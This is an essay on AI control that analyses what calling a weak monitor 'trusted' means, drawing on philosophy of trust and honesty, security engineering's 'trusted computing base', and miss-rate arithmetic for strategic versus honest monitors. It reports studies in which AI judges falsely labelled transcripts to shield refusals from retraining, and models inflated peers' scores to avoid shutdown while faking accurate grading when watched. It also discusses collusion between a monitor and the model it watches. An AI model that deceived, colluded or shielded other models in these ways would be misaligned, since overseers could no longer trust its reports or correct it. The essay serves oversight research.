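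On Simion and Kelp's account, a weak monitor could be trustworthy without being anything like a person. Its design function is to report dangerous actions, so it would be trustworthy to the extent that it was disposed to report them. But its weakness would count against it, because a monitor that misses a third of dangerous commands is bad at its function, however sure we are that it is not scheming. The account would therefore give overseers a reason to call a *good* monitor trustworthy, but it would not justify the label "trusted" as control researchers use it.

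Nejati-Mehr and colleagues are not convinced that a tool can have the kind of obligations that would make it trustworthy. The kettle again suggests why, since it has a function and is defective if it does not switch itself off, but it has not wronged anybody. Simion and Kelp could answer that trustworthiness doesn't require the possibility of wronging someone, but they would then have to give up the connection between trust and betrayal that most of this debate started from.

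### Honesty and the absence of agency

*Honesty and Its Limits* (November 2026) is mainly about what makes an act honest. AI researchers often equate honesty with saying what one believes. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think this is too narrow, and illustrate why with an older example. John asks Mary, whom he has just started dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. That is true, but she also went on a date with him last night, so her answer is dishonest even though nothing in it is false.

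Nejati-Mehr and colleagues hold that an act is honest towards someone insofar as it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. Objective reasons are those that a well-meaning and fully informed bystander would consider when advising the person. Mary has given John reasons to distrust her, even if he never finds out. For trust, they adopt Hawley's account, and they agree with Holton that trusting someone is a way of treating them as a person.

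From this they draw a conclusion about safety arguments:

1. An honest act gives someone reasons for trust, and not just for reliance.
2. To trust or distrust something is one way of treating it as a person.
3. So we can call a system honest or dishonest only if it is appropriate to treat it as a person.
4. Being a person requires agency.
5. So a system without agency can be neither honest nor dishonest.
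6. So a safety argument that depends on a system's having no agency cannot also depend on its being honest.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues criticize the "Scientist AI" proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, a predictor that is supposed to be safe partly because it has no agency. Bengio and colleagues also present honesty as the property that secures its safety. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues advise them to call the system reliable instead. It would be reliable if it always output the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and its data, just as a calculator is reliable if it gives the right sums. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the model much as one would describe a person, so it can call Claude honest without inconsistency, even if the description is wrong. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues take no position on whether any AI system could be a person.

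The choice between "honest" and "reliable" matters because honest people do more than state what they believe. According to *Honesty and Its Limits*, they also volunteer what the other person needs to know and consider what that person will do with the answer. In one of its examples, Norma has read the weather report and believes that it will not rain. If Bob is deciding whether to take an umbrella, she can honestly tell him so. If he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain, she should add that she might be wrong. A calculator neither volunteers information nor considers how its answer will be used. Bengio and colleagues could say that by "honest" they mean only that the system's stated probabilities match the ones it has calculated, without changing their mathematics. But people who replace "honest" with "reliable" lose any assurance that the system will warn them about something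 they forgot to ask, and would need another way to get such warnings.

The second step is probably the weakest. Those who accept Simion and Kelp's account will reject it, and Nejati-Mehr and colleagues concede that their notion of honesty would then apply to Scientist AI after all.

### Honesty and the weak monitor

The argument does not apply directly to a monitor whose overseers trust it because it cannot plan strategically. Such a monitor may still have some agency. A dog has goals and adjusts its behaviour to reach them, but it could not deceive inspectors about its aims for months. The inability argument requires only that the monitor lack the skills to scheme, so one could consistently, if oddly, say that a monitor cannot scheme and is also honest in a simple way.

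In practice, however, much of the evidence that a monitor cannot scheme is also evidence that it cannot be honest in this demanding sense. To do what Norma should do for Bob, a monitor would have to understand what its overseers will do with its report and how much harm an error would cause. A model that barely understands its own situation is unlikely to manage this. Overseers who cite a monitor's weakness as evidence that it cannot scheme should therefore be wary of also claiming that it honestly reports what it has seen.

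Overseers don't need to add this kind of trust for a monitor that only returns scores, since they can measure how often the scores are right. They might be tempted to add it if the monitor also gives explanations in words. Suppose it passes a command with the comment that the command only deletes temporary files. If Pritchard is right that such models have no beliefs to present, the comment is not testimony, even though it reads like a colleague's. The overseers would do better to treat it as another instrument reading and check it against the command.

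A safety argument can still appeal to both a model's weakness and its character if each covers a different possibility. Overseers might argue that a monitor is probably unable to scheme, and that if it is able to, its training makes it unlikely to want to. These claims are consistent because the second applies only if the first is false. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues object to arguments that require a system to be both a mere tool and an honest agent.

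They give a more worrying example for a monitor capable of scheming. Melanie plans to steal all of her victim's money, and prepares by being helpful and truthful until the victim trusts her. Each thing she tells the victim is honest on its own but dishonest as part of the plan. A scheming monitor's accurate reports would be dishonest in the same way, and overseers who read them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

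### "Trusted" as a technical term

Control researchers could reply that philosophical accounts of trust do not apply to their use of the word. Shlegeris explained what "trusted" meant when he introduced it, and the meaning involves no participant stance, commitment or honesty. Mathematicians similarly give "group" and "field" technical meanings that differ from their ordinary ones. If "trusted" just means that the overseers are confident a model is not scheming, then philosophers who show that no one can trust a weak model in the ordinary sense have not found a mistake in AI control.

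This reply seems right as far as the definition goes. Overseers can also call a model "untrusted" while leaving open whether it would be to blame for deceiving them. To suspect a model of scheming is to suspect it of deceiving people, and deception sounds like something we hold persons responsible for. But Jones's share traders show that we can try to anticipate a strategic opponent without expecting anything of them morally, and overseers can plan for a model that might deceive them in the same way.

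The comparison with mathematics fails in one respect. People who read that a monitor is "trusted" may easily draw conclusions that hold only for trusted people, whereas nobody is likely to draw conclusions about algebra from facts about meadows. A manager might infer that the monitor is good at its job, or that it would report a problem outside its instructions, though the definition supports neither conclusion.

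A simple precaution is to replace the word "trusted" with its definition. "The monitor is trusted, so we can accept its explanation of why it passed the command" sounds reasonable until the first clause becomes "we are confident that the monitor is too weak to scheme". A model that weak may have misunderstood the command.

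## What "trusted" means in computer security

In computer security, engineers call a component trusted if the security of the whole system depends on it. They may have no reason to think the component is trustworthy, and they might prefer not to depend on it at all.

The best-known source for this usage is a US Department of Defense (1985) standard, *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book after the colour of its covers. It dealt mainly with computers that held classified information and served many users with different clearances. Such a computer needs a set of rules about who may do what with which information, called a *security policy*, and machinery to enforce those rules.

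### The trusted computing base

The Department of Defense called this machinery the *trusted computing base*, meaning all the hardware and software protection mechanisms that enforce a system's security policy. A word processor doesn't have to belong to it. If the word processor tries to open a file that its user isn't allowed to read, the operating system blocks the attempt, even if someone has tampered with the word processor. The part of the operating system that does the blocking belongs to the base, because nothing else would catch its mistakes.

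The standard modelled this machinery on the *reference monitor*, a concept from a 1972 report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to reach protected data. Nobody should be able to tamper with it or bypass it, and it should be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The Department of Defense warned that the more code a trusted computing base contains, the harder it is to be confident that it works. If the reference monitor is strong enough, most of the other components can be "completely untrusted". Control researchers similarly aim to use capable models without having to trust them.

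The standard also describes a mathematical model of security by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, which divides programs into trusted and untrusted ones. One of its rules stops a program that is working with secret information from writing to a less secret file. This protects against a *Trojan horse*, a useful program with a hidden function, such as copying its user's secrets somewhere a spy can read them. Only untrusted programs have to obey the rule. A program that declassifies documents would need to be exempt so that it could move information into less secret files, and it is trusted because it is in a position to leak secrets.

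### The only doctor on the island

In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), the security engineer Ross Anderson reports that the Department of Defense defines a trusted component as "one which can break the security policy". The 1985 glossary doesn't use this wording, but the idea fits its definition of the trusted computing base. Anderson's first example is a mail guard that lets messages pass from a military computer system classified Secret to one classified Top Secret, but never back. The guard is trusted because Top Secret mail can leak if it fails.

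His second example is a doctor. You trust your doctor to keep your medical records private, which means that the doctor has the records and could leak them to the press through carelessness or malice. You don't trust Anderson with your records, whether or not he likes you, because he doesn't have them. The definition applies equally if you have warm feelings about your doctor or if you have no choice because you live on an island with only one.

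Thomborson, in *Axiomatic and Behavioural Trust*, remarks that the security theorists' definition of trust apparently has little in common with those in sociology and psychology. The definition connects trust with being open to harm, as Baier did, but leaves out goodwill. A patient who relies on the island's only doctor while thinking him a malicious gossip does not trust him in Baier's sense, but in Anderson's sense trusts him exactly as much as a patient who adores him does.

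### How "trusted" came to sound like "trustworthy"

In the 1980s, security specialists distinguished trusted components from trustworthy ones. Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, explains that trusted components were "those that can hurt you", while trustworthy ones came with evidence that they would not. A component could easily be trusted without being trustworthy.

Gollmann describes how later usage confused the two. In 1999, technology companies founded an alliance, later called the Trusted Computing Group, to improve the security of personal computers. Its designs relied on "roots of trust", components that must always behave as expected because nobody could detect their misbehavior. These are trusted components in the old sense. But the group's glossary connected them with the *trustworthiness* of the whole computer, and a "trusted" computer came to mean one that people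 had reason to think would work as expected.

Programmers also began to call code "trusted" if it ran with many privileges. This fits the old sense, because an attacker who finds a flaw in such code may be able to take over the whole machine. But people who hear code called "trusted" may well assume that somebody has checked it and found it safe.

In Gollmann's view, trusted computing bases "do not guarantee trust, they ask for it". The base consists of the components its users have to depend on, and they still need evidence that those components will work. Gollmann saw no immediate harm in specialists using "trust" as a technical term if they all knew what it meant, but he expected more trouble when they spoke to the public, who would take the word in its ordinary sense.

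Gollmann's history is a little too simple, because security specialists were already using "trusted" as a form of approval in the 1980s. The Orange Book defines a trusted computer *system* as one with sufficient safeguards to process information of different sensitivities at the same time, and it grades systems from D, for minimal protection, up to A. In *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, Lampson (1990) wrote that a system is trusted if people believe it to be secure. He added that it must be trusted *for* something, and that security specialists had "tried to take over the word". So the sense Gollmann calls original applied mainly to components, and the word already had another sense at the time.

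### Trust in place of knowledge

In his Cambridge doctoral dissertation, *Trusting in Computer Systems* (1997), William Harbison argued that trust is a substitute for knowledge, not a result of it. He thought the Orange Book had this backwards, because engineers following it analyse and test a system and then declare it trusted. He thought people usually rely on trust when they need to know something but can't find out, perhaps because it would take too long or cost too much.

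Trust therefore belongs to particular people, who know different things and run different risks. Harbison's example is a cash machine. The bank wants to avoid fraud, and its customers want to avoid paying for other people's withdrawals. The bank may have good reason to be satisfied with the machine, but its confidence is a poor guide to the customers' risk. Some customers learned this when they found "phantom" withdrawals on their accounts.

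Harbison also described a financial officer whom he had known for many years. He had no doubts about the man's honesty, but the officer had a drinking problem, and the figures from his department sometimes needed correcting after a long lunch. Harbison trusted the officer but not the figures. He expressed the difference in two definitions, where A and B are people or parts of a system and S is a statement:

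- A *trusts* B about S if, when B says S, A believes that B believes S.
- A *believes* B about S if, when B says S, A believes S.

The first is about honesty and the second is about competence. A weak monitor is in much the same position as the officer after lunch. When it passes a command, its overseers may be confident that it is not concealing a danger it has recognised, without being at all confident that the command is harmless. (If Pritchard is right that such models have no beliefs, Harbison's first definition doesn't strictly apply to them, but there is still a gap between not concealing a danger and noticing it.)

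Harbison's main thesis, that trust is a substitute for knowledge, fits AI control only in part. Overseers who call a model trusted because they tested it and found it too weak to scheme are relying on knowledge. They trust it in Harbison's sense only on questions their tests left open, such as whether the model was trying. But an engineer in another department may have seen no test results, only the words "trusted monitor" in a document, and that engineer's trust does substitute for knowledge.

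He also complained that the Orange Book had no way to handle deceit. This is too harsh, because the rule against writing to less secret files is meant to contain deceitful programs. The complaint is fairer if it concerns deceit inside the trusted computing base, or by the people who run it. The Department of Defense acknowledged that the base could enforce the policy only if administrators entered the right settings, such as each user's clearance. Harbison objected that the department then left these administrators out of the system it was evaluating. Control researchers worry about the same kind of gap when they ask whether a monitor might be scheming.

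### A role and a verdict

Security engineers who call a component trusted are usually describing its role, while control researchers who call a model trusted are stating a judgment about it. The role and the judgment can vary independently, as these examples show.

| | Its failure could break the security policy | Its failure could not break the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseers are confident that it is not scheming** | A weak monitor whose approval is enough for a command to run | The same weak model, playing chess on an isolated computer |
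| **Overseers cannot rule out scheming** | A capable model used as the only monitor | The same capable model, playing chess on an isolated computer |

A security engineer would call both models in the left-hand column trusted, while a control researcher would call both models in the top row trusted. The weak monitor is trusted in both senses, because the arrangement fails if the monitor fails and its overseers have judged that it is not scheming. A capable model used as the only monitor can, without contradiction, be a trusted component in the security sense and an untrusted model in the control sense.

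The two labels also change for different reasons. New evidence about a model can change the verdict on it but not its role. A model gains the role when someone gives it a job on which security depends, even if nobody has learned anything new about it. An engineer who becomes suspicious of a trusted component can make it less trusted in this sense only by redesigning the system so that less depends on it.

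For this reason, security engineers try to have as few trusted components as they can, while control researchers would like more trusted models, especially capable ones. "Trusted" in AI control is closer to what security specialists of the 1980s called "trustworthy", since both words refer to evidence. But the evidence in AI control is only about scheming, whereas a trustworthy mail guard would be one that doesn't leak, whether through malice or a bug.

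### Language models in the trusted computing base

Language models are awkward components for a trusted computing base. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers traditionally built the base from parts that behave predictably. For example, a processor can mark an area of memory so that it never runs anything stored there as a program. In many AI systems the model itself becomes a central part of the base, although its behaviour is probabilistic and nobody fully understands how it works. If a model correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can still exploit the other 1%. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a foundation.

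Choosing a weak model doesn't solve this problem. The reference monitor had to be small enough for people to analyse completely, and even a small language model has far too many parameters for that.

Another approach is to keep models out of the base altogether. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design in which conventional software enforces the rules. In this design, language models and other classifiers stay outside the base, and their outputs can take effect only by passing through that software. This works well for a rule such as "the agent may not write to this folder", which a program can check without judgement.

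It works less well for a rule such as "the agent may not do anything suspicious". *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* allows that some decisions, such as spotting abnormal behaviour, may still depend on a classifier outside the base, and says the guarantee then covers how the system carries out the decision, not the classifier itself. But if the policy forbids destructive commands and the software runs whatever the classifier approves, a mistake by the classifier can break the policy. The classifier is then trusted by Anderson's definition, even if the designers left it outside the base.

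### Mistaking a dependence for an assurance

Suppose a company lets an AI agent run commands on the computers that hold its customer records. A weak monitor reads each command first, and any command it passes runs at once. In the design notes, a security engineer calls the monitor a trusted component. The engineer is warning that if the monitor misses a command to delete the records, the agent will delete them.

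A manager who is looking for savings reads the note. The manager has also heard from the company's safety researchers that the monitor is a trusted model, and reasons as follows:

1. The monitor is trusted.
2. We can depend on things that are trusted.
3. So we can depend on the monitor to protect the records.

The manager then cancels the nightly backups.

The first step is true in both senses of "trusted", but the second is true in neither. In the engineer's sense, the company already depends on the component, but that doesn't make it safe to depend on. In the researchers' sense, the company can depend on the monitor not to scheme, but the monitor may still miss dangerous commands.

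The engineer's warning was a good reason to keep the backups. If the agent cannot reach them, the company might lose a day's work to a missed command, but the survival of its records would no longer depend on the monitor alone.

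## What relying on a weaker monitor assumes

A monitor can fail to report a dangerous command because it did not see the danger, or because it saw the danger and kept quiet. Olli Järviniemi bases an account of trustworthiness on this difference in *Trustworthy and untrustworthy models*. The post imagines a company that uses a new model, Smart, for research and has a weaker model, Weak, check each action before it runs. Järviniemi lists six ways in which Weak could fail to stop Smart from escaping. In five of them, Weak or the arrangement around it is not good enough. For example, Smart's attempt may be too subtle for Weak, or unlike anything in Weak's training. Weak may also rank the attempt among the most suspicious 0.012% of actions when the company can afford to have people read only the top 0.01%. In the sixth case, Weak knows that Smart is escaping, expects to like the result, and deliberately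 tells nobody.

For Järviniemi, a monitor is trustworthy if it isn't trying to fail its overseers in this deliberate way. This is a modest standard, since a monitor that missed half of all dangerous commands because it wasn't capable enough to recognize them would still meet it. Järviniemi takes "scheming" to be mainly about how a model behaves in training, and preferred "trustworthy" because overseers ultimately care about what a model does in use.

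Honest and strategic failures can look identical from outside, since in both cases a dangerous command runs and no report arrives. Järviniemi gives the example of a monitor that testers cannot talk out of reporting, but that stays silent in real use after the watched model has argued for silence. Perhaps the watched model argued better than the testers did. Or perhaps the monitor could tell that people had written the test arguments, and reported because it knew it was being tested. Its record would be the same either way, but the second explanation requires much more of the monitor, which would have to understand its situation, think about what its silence would lead to, and care about outcomes beyond its task. Overseers can look for those traits even when the record doesn't show which explanation is right.

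Researchers can also vary what the monitor has to gain. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as helping with mass surveillance. The judges had to decide whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. One version of the prompt told the judge that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train such behaviour out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its 90 attempts with this prompt. When the prompt attached the same consequence to the "compliant" label instead, its error rate fell to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

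The transcripts and the correct answers had not changed, so difficulty in understanding them cannot explain the difference. In one attempt the judge even wrote in its reasoning that the literal answer was "non-compliant" before giving the other label. The rates themselves are a poor guide to how common the problem is. Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, and judges from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot went wrong in at most 14.4% of attempts. But the method is useful beyond this case, because an honest error should not depend on what people will do with the answer. (It works only if the monitor believes what the prompt tells it about the consequences.)

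Overseers who rely on a weaker monitor to catch another model's dangerous actions are assuming at least six things:

1. The monitor is not acting strategically.
2. It is good enough at spotting dangerous actions.
3. Its failures are independent of what the watched model is trying to do.
4. What the tests showed still holds with the prompts, tools and reasoning time used in practice.
5. People act on its reports.
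6. The people who called it trusted judged well and were candid about what they found.

The label "trusted" covers only the first assumption. The assumptions also call for different attitudes, because some are about a tool and others are about people. *Trustworthy AI*, a philosophical paper, argues that the goal of trustworthy AI is irresponsible if trusting a system means becoming negligent about safety, and incoherent if it means crediting the system with social capacities it doesn't have. Overseers can avoid both mistakes if they know when they are relying on a device they should keep checking and when they are trusting a colleague.

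### Whether the monitor is acting strategically

For a weak monitor, this assumption rests on the inability argument. The overseers rely on a tool's limits, much as the sender relies on the messenger's illiteracy.

The experiment with judges suggests that those limits may have to be rather severe. The Claude judges understood what developers would do with their labels, objected to that use, and gave false ones, none of which required a long-term plan for power. A monitor might be able to do the same even if it were very bad at the covert office work that Phuong and colleagues tested.

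Smaller models also behave this way. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, took misaligned actions to protect another AI model without being asked. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes models that inflated the scores of underperforming peers to keep them above the shutdown threshold. In some cases, a model pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were watching. So it isn't safe to assume that a model is too weak to act strategically just because its developer sells a stronger one.

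Tests that look for planning could miss some untrustworthy models. Järviniemi describes *opportunists*, which behave like well-meaning models until they see a good chance to gain power, and which may not know beforehand that they would take it. Järviniemi no longer fully endorses the classification this category comes from. But if such models exist, overseers who look for a plan before the opportunity arises won't find one, because the models haven't formed one yet.

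If the monitor is strategic, its overseers lose a few reports and can no longer learn much from its good record, because it might be choosing its misses, as the monitor in the earlier example chose its ten.

Overseers of a stronger monitor usually need evidence about what it tends to do, rather than what it is unable to do. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained why it trusted the earlier Claude models that had run and scored many of its tests. Its confidence came mainly from the dozens of hours people had spent reviewing the models' outputs, and partly from Opus 4.5's consistent behaviour in real use. Overseers who depend on such evidence are closer to trusting a colleague than to using an instrument, whether or not anyone can trust a model in the full sense.

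### Whether it is good enough

Competence is easier to establish. Overseers can show the monitor a mixture of dangerous and harmless actions and count its mistakes. If it misses too much, dangerous commands will run, but the overseers don't have to wonder about its motives and can try to improve it.

A weaker model can sometimes monitor a stronger one effectively. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that GPT-4o could do this by reading the stronger model's chain of thought for signs of cheating on programming tasks. Reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, so the weaker monitor's success depended partly on what it was allowed to see.

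Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, separated a monitor's ability from the help its overseers give it. Nine models monitored a service that stores private details for several customers. Each model saw one customer's request and the service's reply, and had to decide whether the reply contained another customer's data. When the reply gave a plausible delivery address, nobody could have told from the reply alone whose address it was, so the monitors' chance-level score was the best possible result. In other cases the service gave "O+", a blood group, as the delivery address. A twenty-line program scored 100% on these, while the monitors averaged only 60.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

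Xu then told the monitors to check whether the value was the right kind for the request, and their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Xu found no sign that the more capable models had done better without this advice, but with only nine models, Xu could have detected only a large effect.

For plausible addresses, the monitors stayed at chance when Xu only asked them to imagine how the service would have replied if the other customers' data had been different. They reached 90% when Xu actually ran the request again with different data and told them how to compare the two replies. A monitor's unintentional misses therefore depend a good deal on the people who set it up. Those people can often reduce such misses without choosing a more capable model, and a better checklist is unlikely to make a weak model better at scheming.

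### Trading one kind of miss for another

If a stronger monitor misses less by accident but is more likely to be strategic, overseers have to compare the two risks. Let p be the probability that the monitor is strategic, given that the watched model is attacking. Let m be the proportion of dangerous actions that the monitor misses if it is honest. If a strategic monitor always stays silent, then

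total miss rate = p + (1 − p) × m.

As an illustration, a weak monitor with p = 0.01 and m = 0.20 has a total miss rate of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.208, or 20.8%. A stronger monitor with p = 0.10 and m = 0.05 has a total miss rate of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145, or 14.5%. The stronger monitor is the better choice even though it is ten times as likely to be strategic. If its honest miss rate stays at 5%, it remains better until its p reaches about 0.17.

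| Chance that the stronger monitor is strategic | Its total miss rate | The weak monitor's total miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 20.8% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 20.8% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 20.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 20.8% |

If better instructions halved the weak monitor's honest misses, its total would fall to 10.9%, and the stronger monitor would be better only if its p were below about 6%.

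The number of dangerous actions matters too. Suppose the watched model has to get two of them past the monitor, and an honest monitor's misses are independent. An honest weak monitor would miss both only 4% of the time, but a strategic monitor would report neither. The chance of missing both is then about 5.0% for the weak monitor and about 10.2% for the stronger one, so the weak monitor is now the better choice. With more actions, each monitor's chance of missing all of them falls towards its value of p.

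Anthropic made a similar argument based on repeated attempts in its August 2026 risk report. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about that report, Anthropic argued that a model causing harm would probably make several attempts, that many of these would be monitored, and that the company would probably detect at least one. The argument is weaker if the monitor's unintentional misses are not random.

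Overseers can estimate m by testing, but they have no comparable way to measure p. They can still use the formula to work out how large p would have to be to change their choice. They might reasonably be confident that p is below a threshold of 17%, but probably not below one of 2%.

### When the monitor resembles the model it watches

The definition of p assumes that the watched model is attacking, which is easy to overlook. Suppose overseers think there is a 5% chance that a model is a schemer, and they use one copy of it to do the work and another to monitor the first. Before they know anything more, the chance that the monitor is a schemer is also 5%. But if the worker is attacking, it is probably a schemer, and so is the monitor, because they are the same model. In that case p may be close to 1, and the total miss rate close to 100%, however good the monitor is at recognising danger.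 Järviniemi points out that a company that doesn't trust a model to do research without trying to escape probably can't trust it to report its own escape attempts.

p need not be exactly 1. The two copies have different instructions, and Järviniemi expects models to plan against their overseers only in certain kinds of work, if they do so at all. A copy might also care about its own fate and not that of the other copy. But overseers would need evidence for one of these possibilities before they relied on it.

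Models that are closely related raise a milder form of the problem. Anthropic used Opus 4.5 to watch for misaligned actions in its employees' coding sessions, including those with Opus 4.6. It also argued that the two models were similar enough for its good experience with Opus 4.5 to count as evidence about Opus 4.6. That is reasonable, but by the same reasoning, an attack by Opus 4.6 would give Anthropic reason to think worse of Opus 4.5 when it most needed that model's reports.

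Monitoring might fail simply because the two models share an objection. Lynch and colleagues describe a possible case in which a research agent sabotages a training run it disagrees with, and the judge doesn't report this because it disagrees with the run too. They observed sabotage and false labelling only in separate simulations.

A monitor may also rate its own work leniently without any strategy behind it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same actions in different formats. The models tended to be more lenient when an action appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve code in which the model had followed malicious instructions planted in a file. Just telling a model that it had written the code had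 little effect. This failure might look like collusion from outside, but overseers can reduce it by showing the monitor each action in a new conversation.

Choosing a monitor from another developer may not help much with honest mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim, which nobody would discover by checking whether the models agree. If one model accepts a proportion a of false claims, the other accepts a proportion b, and r is the correlation between their mistakes, then both accept

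a × b + r × √(a(1 − a)) × √(b(1 − b)).

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the two models would share mistakes on 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, and on 5% if the less accurate model also made every mistake the better one made. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, shared mistakes rose slightly.

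A weak monitor might have an advantage here. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. But a weak monitor also makes more mistakes. Suppose that the worker and a strong monitor each accept 5% of false claims, while a weak monitor accepts 20%. If the correlation with the worker's errors is 0.26 for the weak monitor and 0.36 for the strong one, the weak monitor shares the worker's mistake on 3.3% of false claims and the strong monitor on 2.0%. If the correlations are instead 0.1 and 0.4, the weak monitor does slightly better, at about 1.9% against 2.2%. The weak monitor's errors would therefore have to be much less correlated with the worker's to make up for its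 lower accuracy.

These figures describe honest workers. A scheming worker may know exactly what its command will do and can choose when to act, so overseers should expect the monitor to miss a larger share of its commands than of a random sample. Assuming independence still means relying on tools, but on two tools together, so overseers can't establish independence by testing the monitor alone.

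### Whether the tests still apply

A test result applies to a model in a particular set-up. Khullar and colleagues warn that researchers often test monitors on fixed examples produced by another model or a person. In their own tests, self-monitors could look nearly as good as ordinary monitors on such examples but do much worse when reviewing actions they had just taken. Developers who saw only the results on fixed examples could unknowingly deploy an inadequate monitor.

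Instructions can make just as much difference to strategic failure. When Lynch and colleagues gave their judges a stricter definition of non-compliance, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. It gave no valid label in 75.6% of attempts, usually because it refused to, so the fall was not due to greater accuracy. This would still be an improvement in a monitor, since overseers can notice a refusal and ask someone else to check the command.

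The limit on how much the model could write also affected the results. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 50.0% of attempts with a limit of about 10,000 tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word), and in 74.4% with a limit of about 32,000. The first rate was lower because the 10,000-token limit cut off some attempts before the model reached its answer. Overseers who tested the model only with that limit would have underestimated the problem.

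Suppose a company tests a weak monitor with a short prompt, no tools and little time to reason, and concludes that it can't scheme. A year later, an engineer gives it a search tool and a memory of past cases to help it catch more. Those changes may improve its honest miss rate, but the company has tested only the old set-up. Whether the new version can scheme is a question about a tool, but the company is also trusting the engineer to realise that the old result may no longer apply and to ask for new tests. If the engineer had agreed to do so and didn't bother, colleagues could fairly feel let down.

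### Whether anyone acts on the reports

A monitor prevents harm only if its reports lead to action. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic said its monitor for coding sessions produced around 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a third stage summarised the rest. A researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

In early tests, the monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, and at least 98% in two smaller sets. Those results covered only the first stage. Anthropic had not evaluated the filter or tested how well its later investigations would catch a misaligned model. It expected them to catch blatant misbehaviour but thought they might miss subtler kinds.

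People can also ignore a correct warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitors that checked training tasks for flaws, such as ways for a model to earn rewards by cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The Opus 4.6 report had described a similar problem among Anthropic employees who approved commands before they ran. They had probably become less careful because almost none of the commands they saw were malicious.

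How carefully people handle a monitor's reports can matter more than which monitor the company uses. In the illustrative example, the weak monitor reports 79.2% of attacks and the stronger one 85.5%. If people deal properly with only half of the reports, the company stops 39.6% of attacks with the weak monitor and 42.8% with the stronger one. If they deal properly with 60% of the weak monitor's reports, the company stops 47.5% of attacks.

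Some harm may also happen where there is no monitor. A list by thezvi of problems that Anthropic disclosed in August includes a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

Accounts of trust as commitment fit this assumption well, because reviewers have taken on a job, know that others are counting on them, and can say when they are unable to do it. A reviewer who approves every command unread to get home early has broken a commitment, but one who cannot read 10,000 flags a week has not betrayed anyone. In that case the fault lies with whoever designed the job, and the company would do better to hire more reviewers or reduce false alarms than to ask for more dedication.

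### Whether the people behind the label judged well

Most people who depend on a monitor are like the engineer who has seen only the words "trusted monitor" in a document. They trust someone else to have chosen suitable tests, read the results fairly and reported the failures. If that trust is misplaced, they may be wrong about both p and m and have no reason to suspect it.

Xu first asked two frontier models to check the test scenarios, and both approved all 40. A simple statistical test then showed that the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have got the right answer from a pattern unrelated to the leak. Xu reported that correcting this overturned three of the paper's findings, and concluded that researchers should prove such tests sound mechanically instead of asking models to approve them.

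A small omission can also change what readers believe about a monitor. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic issued a correction clarifying that it had tested only a key component of its monitoring system against simulated attacks. Readers of the original version could have thought that the tests also covered the system's later stages.

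Admitting a mistake may lower people's confidence in the monitor while giving them more reason to trust those who run it. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Mythos's chains of thought to the system that assigns rewards in training, which could teach a model to hide its intentions in its reasoning. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research argued that the error significantly reduced confidence in what monitors could learn from that reasoning. Redwood also thanked Anthropic for reporting enough to allow outside scrutiny. If Anthropic had said nothing, people outside the company would have gone on relying on those monitors.

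Independent reviews can reduce how much outsiders have to take on trust. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and one by METR. But outside reviewers still have to trust the company not to leave out tests that went badly.

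## Whether checking a model means distrusting it

A company may call a model untrusted and have a monitor read every command it issues even though the model has done nothing wrong and its overseers think it is probably harmless. The monitoring can still seem like distrust, because between people it often would be. An employee who learned that a colleague was reading all her emails before they went out would want to know what she had done wrong.

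### Between trust and distrust

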